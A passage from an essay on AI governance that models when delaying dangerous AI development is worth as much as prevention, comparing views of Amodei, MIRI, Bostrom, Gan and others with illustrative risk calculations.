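Events in 2026 partly support the reply. Alberto, a newsletter writer, reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI. Yet in the same month the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The July attack on Hugging Face may have helped bring this about, but a hotline is far less than an agreement to slow down.

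In both cases, however, governments negotiated after a fright, and neither side had bombed the other's weapons sites or datacentres. Iran did suffer such attacks, and no settlement had followed by November 2026. Fear of an accident or a war seems more likely to lead governments to negotiate than the damage from an attack. An attacker who hopes for negotiations would at least have to stop attacking during talks and offer terms its victim could accept.

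### Delay early in development or near the end

Delaying when models are close to the dangerous capability has clear advantages. Those models most resemble the one people are worried about, researchers have better evidence of what goes wrong, and AI agents can do more of the research. If half the work went ten times as fast, as in the earlier example, each month near the end would produce as much research as 1.8 months at the old pace.

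But there may be very few such months. CA23 argues that Anthropic's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then spend its lead on alignment before continuing. Amodei denies that his "race to the top" means rushing to build AI before others do. CA23 accepts that commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy and has probably led some competitors to improve their safety practices. But if Anthropic's lead is only one month, spending it on alignment would gain less than two months' worth of research. An early restriction that delayed the capability by two years would allow far more research, as long as work on weaker models was at least somewhat useful.

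Early delay is also better suited to work that doesn't need advanced models. Governments can use it to write laws, negotiate and build verification tools, none of which will become ten times faster just because AI research does. Restrictions on future chip supply gain the most time when they start early. But early evidence is weaker, so fewer people will support a costly restriction, and some of the research may not apply to later models.

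Whether a pause now would be early or late depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. On Amodei's September forecast, agents that could take over the internet might be three to nine months away, so a pause to prevent that would already be late. Superintelligence may be further off. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as the United States could without losing. This plan would use the early months for diplomacy and save some of the US lead for safety work near the end, but the longer the pause during talks, the less of that lead would remain.

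## When is delay worth as much as prevention?

A delay can be worth as much as prevention if people use it to make the AI nearly safe, or if it leads to a lasting halt. Otherwise it usually removes only part of the risk and can do more harm than good.

### A simple comparison

Four quantities are enough for a rough sum:

- *r* is the risk of catastrophe if the developer completes the run now.
- *r*′ is the risk that remains after people have spent the usable time on safety work.
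- *q* is the chance that a temporary halt becomes permanent, for example because governments turn it into a lasting treaty.
- *c* is the risk that the intervention itself adds, such as the risk of war.

The total risk with the delay is then

(1 − *q*) × *r*′ + *c*.

If the risk halves with every *h* years of usable time, *u* usable years reduce it to *r*′ = *r* ÷ 2<sup>*u*/*h*</sup>.

This example starts with a 20% risk of a catastrophic outcome, the figure that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gave in 2023, as Scher and colleagues report. The other numbers are invented. An intervention delays the dangerous model by two years, half of the delay is usable, and the risk halves with every two usable years. One usable year then reduces the risk from 20% to 14.1%. If there is also a 10% chance that the halt becomes permanent, the risk falls to 12.7%. If the intervention also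 adds two percentage points of conflict risk, the total rises to 14.7%.

The delay lowers the risk by 5.3 percentage points. Prevention with no downsides would remove all 20, so the delay is worth about a quarter as much. If none of the time were usable and the halt had no chance of becoming permanent, the same delay would raise the risk from 20% to 22%.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others as they were.

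| Change to the illustration | Risk with the delay | Points saved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 5.3 |
| None of the time is usable | 20.0% | 0 |
| All of the time is usable | 11.0% | 9.0 |
| Risk halves every usable year | 11.0% | 9.0 |
| Risk halves every four usable years | 17.1% | 2.9 |
| No chance of permanence | 16.1% | 3.9 |
| 50% chance of permanence | 9.1% | 10.9 |
| No added conflict risk | 12.7% | 7.3 |
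| Five points of added conflict risk | 17.7% | 2.3 |
| The delay lasts one year | 17.1% | 2.9 |
| The delay lasts five years | 9.6% | 10.4 |

The usable share of the delay and the chance of permanence make the most difference. Making all of a two-year delay usable would achieve as much as doubling its length, and would postpone the benefits of AI by less. The added conflict risk also matters, because if it exceeds 7.3 points, the delay does more harm than good.

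The value of delay also depends on the starting risk. If that risk is 50%, the same delay lowers the total risk by 16 points. If it is 5%, the total rises to 5.2%, because the two points of conflict risk exceed the reduction in AI risk. People who think the AI risk is small should therefore be much more reluctant to use force, even if they agree about everything else.

The least certain number is the rate at which research lowers the risk. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, notes that nobody has measured it. He estimates it from the AI Futures Project's judgements, which imply that the danger from a given model halves every 2.9 months if a company puts all its compute into safety research. At that rate, one usable year would cut a 20% risk to about 1%, and the delay in the illustration would be worth most of what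 prevention is worth. Because the rate comes from forecasters' opinions, it is too uncertain to plan around, but it is a reason to keep an open mind about short delays.

Gan also shows how a company could gain more from a delay than its length suggests, because its compute keeps growing while it does safety work. If compute doubles every six months, a company that starts a year late can follow its original development schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. In his scenario, the company finishes at most a year late and faces an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed. For the 8% figure, he assumes that safety research is somewhat less productive than the fitted rate and that the company uses the spare compute for safety, which outsiders would have trouble checking.

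### When real prevention is no better than delay

Prevention has costs and can fail. If an attempt at prevention adds *k* points of risk and has a chance *f* of collapsing, it leaves a risk of roughly

*f* × *r* + *k*.

With a 50% chance of collapse and five points of added risk, that comes to 15%, slightly worse than the two-year delay. This understates the value of prevention a little, since a treaty that collapsed after ten years would still have given people ten years to work. But it shows why we should compare two plans that governments might actually carry out, instead of a flawed delay and a perfect ban.

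A long enough delay also counts as prevention, because the definition at the start includes waiting until people can build the AI safely. At the rate in the illustration, reducing a 20% risk to 1% takes 8.6 usable years, or about 17 calendar years if half the time is usable. If the risk halved only every five usable years, the same reduction would take 43 calendar years.

### Repeating a delay

A government might be able to get the same result by delaying the project again whenever it was about to restart. Suppose each delay lasts two years, has the same effect as the first, and adds another two percentage points of conflict risk unless an earlier halt has become permanent.

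| Number of two-year delays | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% |
| 1 | 14.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% |
| 3 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 10.2% |
| 5 | 10.3% |

The fifth delay increases overall risk, because the remaining AI risk is by then so low that another round of safety work removes less risk than the intervention adds. A single ten-year halt would leave a risk of only 5.2%, assuming the same usable share, a one-time two-point risk of conflict and the same 10% chance of becoming permanent.

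Repeated attacks are therefore a poor substitute for a lasting agreement. They would probably do worse than the table suggests, because time gained by force is harder to use. Renewing a court order or extending a treaty adds much less danger each time than another attack does, so those delays can be worth repeating for longer.

### What the sum leaves out

The calculation doesn't account for when a catastrophe happens. If a 20% risk of everyone dying stays at 20% but comes two years later, each person gains 0.4 years (nearly five months) of expected life, even if nobody does any safety work in that time. But if an intervention added a two-percentage-point risk of a conflict that killed everyone, it would take 0.8 years of expected life from someone with 40 years to live, so the gain from delay wouldn't justify it.

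Gan distinguishes the danger of moving to a more capable model from the danger of having a model in use, which builds up every month. A pause stops the move, but the danger from models already in use continues. If existing models carried a risk of 0.1 points a month, using them for two extra years would add 2.4 points, nearly half of what the delay in the illustration saves.

McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, also considers dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might remove, such as those from synthetic biology. He concludes that delay tends to lower the total risk if the AI risk is large compared with the others. If those other dangers added 0.1 percentage points of risk a year, a figure made up for illustration, they would add only 0.2 points over a two-year delay but about five over 50 years, so they are mainly an argument against very long halts.

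People also have to wait for whatever good the AI would have done. In Gan's scenario, the delay described above makes customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two. The loss from delayed medical advances may be larger. About 170,000 people die every day, or 124 million in two years, and advanced AI might have saved some of them, though probably not most of them straight away, because new treatments need clinical trials and then have to reach patients.

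Prevention postpones these benefits for longer, perhaps forever, and also carries a political risk. Barnett and Scher favour a halt, but they see a medium risk that it would lock the world into bad conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. They think the risk would be higher if the US government raced to control AI itself.

### Those who want a halt of decades

MIRI's researchers expect near-term superintelligence to cause human extinction by default, and they think a halt might have to last decades. Under their assumptions, the illustration's arithmetic supports this view. If the starting risk is 95%, the illustration's two-year delay reduces it only to 67%, before adding any conflict risk. Reducing it to 1% would take 26 calendar years at the illustration's rate of progress, and MIRI's researchers would probably expect slower progress.

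Scher and colleagues argue that their case doesn't depend on such a high estimate, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They point out that in industries such as nuclear power, society takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a good argument against accepting the risk casually, but it doesn't settle how long to wait, because the benefits and harms of waiting are also much larger than those of a single power station.

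Others would tie a halt to conditions rather than a number of years. Lord Hunt, a Labour member of the British House of Lords, supports a prohibition until scientists agree that superintelligence can be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports building it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he cites the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 98% of countries have ratified, as evidence that broad agreements are possible. A condition is better than a fixed date if nobody knows how fast research will go. But someone must decide when the condition is met, and a government that wanted the halt to continue could always ask for more evidence.

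The case for a decades-long halt depends on how slowly the risk falls with usable time and how low it must be before anyone proceeds. If research could halve the risk every few months, MIRI's standard might not require a halt that long.

### Those who want a modest slowdown

Amodei's claim that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk depends on the same rate of progress, which he estimates more hopefully. If all of the time were usable, two years at the illustration's rate would reduce a 20% risk to 10%, a great reduction by most standards. To reach 1% in two years, the risk would have to halve about every five and a half months.

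A modest slowdown has the advantage that *c* can be close to zero, because a company that uses up its own lead doesn't need a treaty or a threat of force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom finds this kind of pause relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adds that the competitor might also agree to stop if the case for more precautions is very clear.

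The same feature limits what the slowdown can achieve. If it lasts six months and half of that time is usable, a 20% risk falls only to 18.3%. That reduction is worth having if the slowdown has few downsides, but it is less than a tenth of what prevention with no downsides would save. People who favour a short delay and expect it to make AI safe must believe that safety research is unusually productive near the end, that the risk was low to begin with, or both.

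### Those who value delay as bargaining time

Even if researchers learned nothing during a delay, it could be valuable as time to negotiate. Lifland would pause early and use the time to negotiate with China. Barnett and Scher ask what could turn a period of mutual sabotage threats into an international agreement with inspections. They suggest studying credible promises of non-aggression and ways to share the benefits of AI.

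For these people, the most important term is *q*, the chance that a temporary halt leads to a permanent one. If the starting risk is 20%, and a delay adds two percentage points of conflict risk but no usable research time, the delay breaks even when *q* is 10%. If *q* is 50%, the total risk falls to 12%, which is lower than in the original illustration.

The chance depends heavily on how the delay comes about. A pause that both sides chose would at least show them that pausing is possible, whereas an attack would give the target a grievance. Some leaders say they would stop if others did. According to Hunt, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Such a statement is easy to make before anyone has made a firm offer, but it suggests that the first pause could have more influence than its length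 implies.

Bostrom sees some room for a limited deal too. If American and Chinese projects were level when dangerous systems were about to appear, neither could stop alone without falling behind, but the two countries might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors checking that their biggest AI centres were idle. A fixed end date would probably make the deal easier to sign, but it would also lower *q* unless negotiators used the time to prepare a longer agreement.

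### Those who think delay does net harm

Bostrom's paper gives the most detailed case for short delays or none. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Everyone alive today will eventually die, but a superintelligence might cure ageing and disease.

His simplest model compares launching a superintelligence at once with never launching it. People have 40 years left on average without it. With it, they would have about 1,400, the life expectancy of someone who always had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If *x* is the risk that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

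(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

That holds for any risk below 97%. If the AI added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. These figures don't show whether a short delay would be even better.

Bostrom therefore adds safety research that lowers the risk by a steady percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly death rate before the launch, *m*<sub>1</sub> the rate afterwards, and *k* the rate at which research lowers the risk. It follows from his assumptions that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk has fallen to

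(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) ÷ (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*).

With a starting risk of 20%, the best wait in the model is 8.1 months if research lowers the risk by 10% a year, and 2.6 years if the reduction is 50% a year. If research doesn't lower the risk at all, it is best to launch immediately. The best wait is also shorter when research is very fast, because the work is soon done.

The model's estimate of the harm from a short delay is too high. It assumes that one person in 40 (2.5%) dies every year, which gives an average of 40 remaining years of life. About 170,000 people die each day, so the actual rate is about 0.8% a year, less than a third of the assumed rate. It is lower because most people alive today will die decades from now. With the actual rate and an ageing population, the best wait in the 10% case is about ten years instead of eight months. In a version where life after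 the launch is twice as good and people value the future 3% less each year, the same corrections change the best choice from launching at once to waiting a little over two years.

Permanence has the opposite effect here from its effect in the first comparison. With the actual death rate and a 1,400-year prize, launching now at a 20% risk gives an expected 1,120 years of life per person. The two-year delay that lowers the risk to 14.1% raises this to about 1,186 years. If the halt has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, the expected value of delay falls to 1,071 years, which is worse than launching now even before counting the risk of conflict. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance of permanence stays below about 6%.

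On these values, a short delay is far better than prevention, which leaves people with 40 more years of life. This may be the deepest disagreement between Bostrom and MIRI. MIRI counts a pause that becomes a lasting ban as a success, whereas Bostrom lists it among the ways a pause can go wrong. He suggests it could happen without anyone intending it. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, each new group may have its own reasons to wait a few more decades.

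He also worries that a pause could come so early that people conclude it was pointless, that an exemption could move AI work into the military, and that a recession could make countries more hostile to each other. These outcomes are plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely they are. He accepts that a failed campaign for a pause could still increase funding for safety work.

Bostrom favors some delays. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the first AGI exists, when researchers can study the actual system. If the risk today is 20%, the best pause at that point lasts between about four months and 1.3 years in seven of his eight scenarios. In some scenarios he would speed up earlier development to reach this stage sooner. His pause comes after the system is built and before it is widely released, whereas stopping a training run early happens before the system is finished.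 The finished system's weights could be stolen during his pause, a risk his model leaves out.

Critics of the paper mostly object to what its model counts. The model includes only people alive today, so human extinction is no worse in it than the same deaths spread over time. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström objects that the paper ignores his concern for future generations. He also thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and says the paper doesn't discuss consent.

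Commenting on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit writes that ordinary people want things the calculation leaves out, such as a world that doesn't end. Oliver Habryka adds that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replies that he was working out one moral view that he doesn't endorse as the whole truth. He had warned in the paper that it doesn't support any particular policy by itself. Even so, the critics are right that the choice of whom to count largely determines the answer. Bostrom notes that his earlier work found very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and the delay lowers the risk of extinction.

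*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes that longer view, arguing that nobody can predict effects over a billion years well enough to justify devastating losses in the coming decades. This is a fair objection to precise calculations about the distant future, but a weaker one to preventing extinction, because we can know that extinction would rule out future generations without predicting much about them.

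The case that delay does net harm therefore depends on how much AI would benefit people alive now and how much weight future people deserve. The size of the benefit matters even if future people are given no weight. If AI would add only 20 years of life, the delay in the illustration raises life expectancy from 48 years to about 50, even with a 10% chance that the delay becomes permanent and two percentage points of conflict risk.

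Individuals also have different interests, because people who are old or seriously ill have more to gain from an early launch than the young, who can wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* warns that selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should be willing to take bigger risks than would be best for humanity. That is a reason to be careful about who chooses the launch date. Better medicine could reduce the conflict. Bostrom says in the forum discussion that progress against ageing would lengthen the best delay, and that if people were safe both individually and collectively, even his approach would favour a much slower pace.
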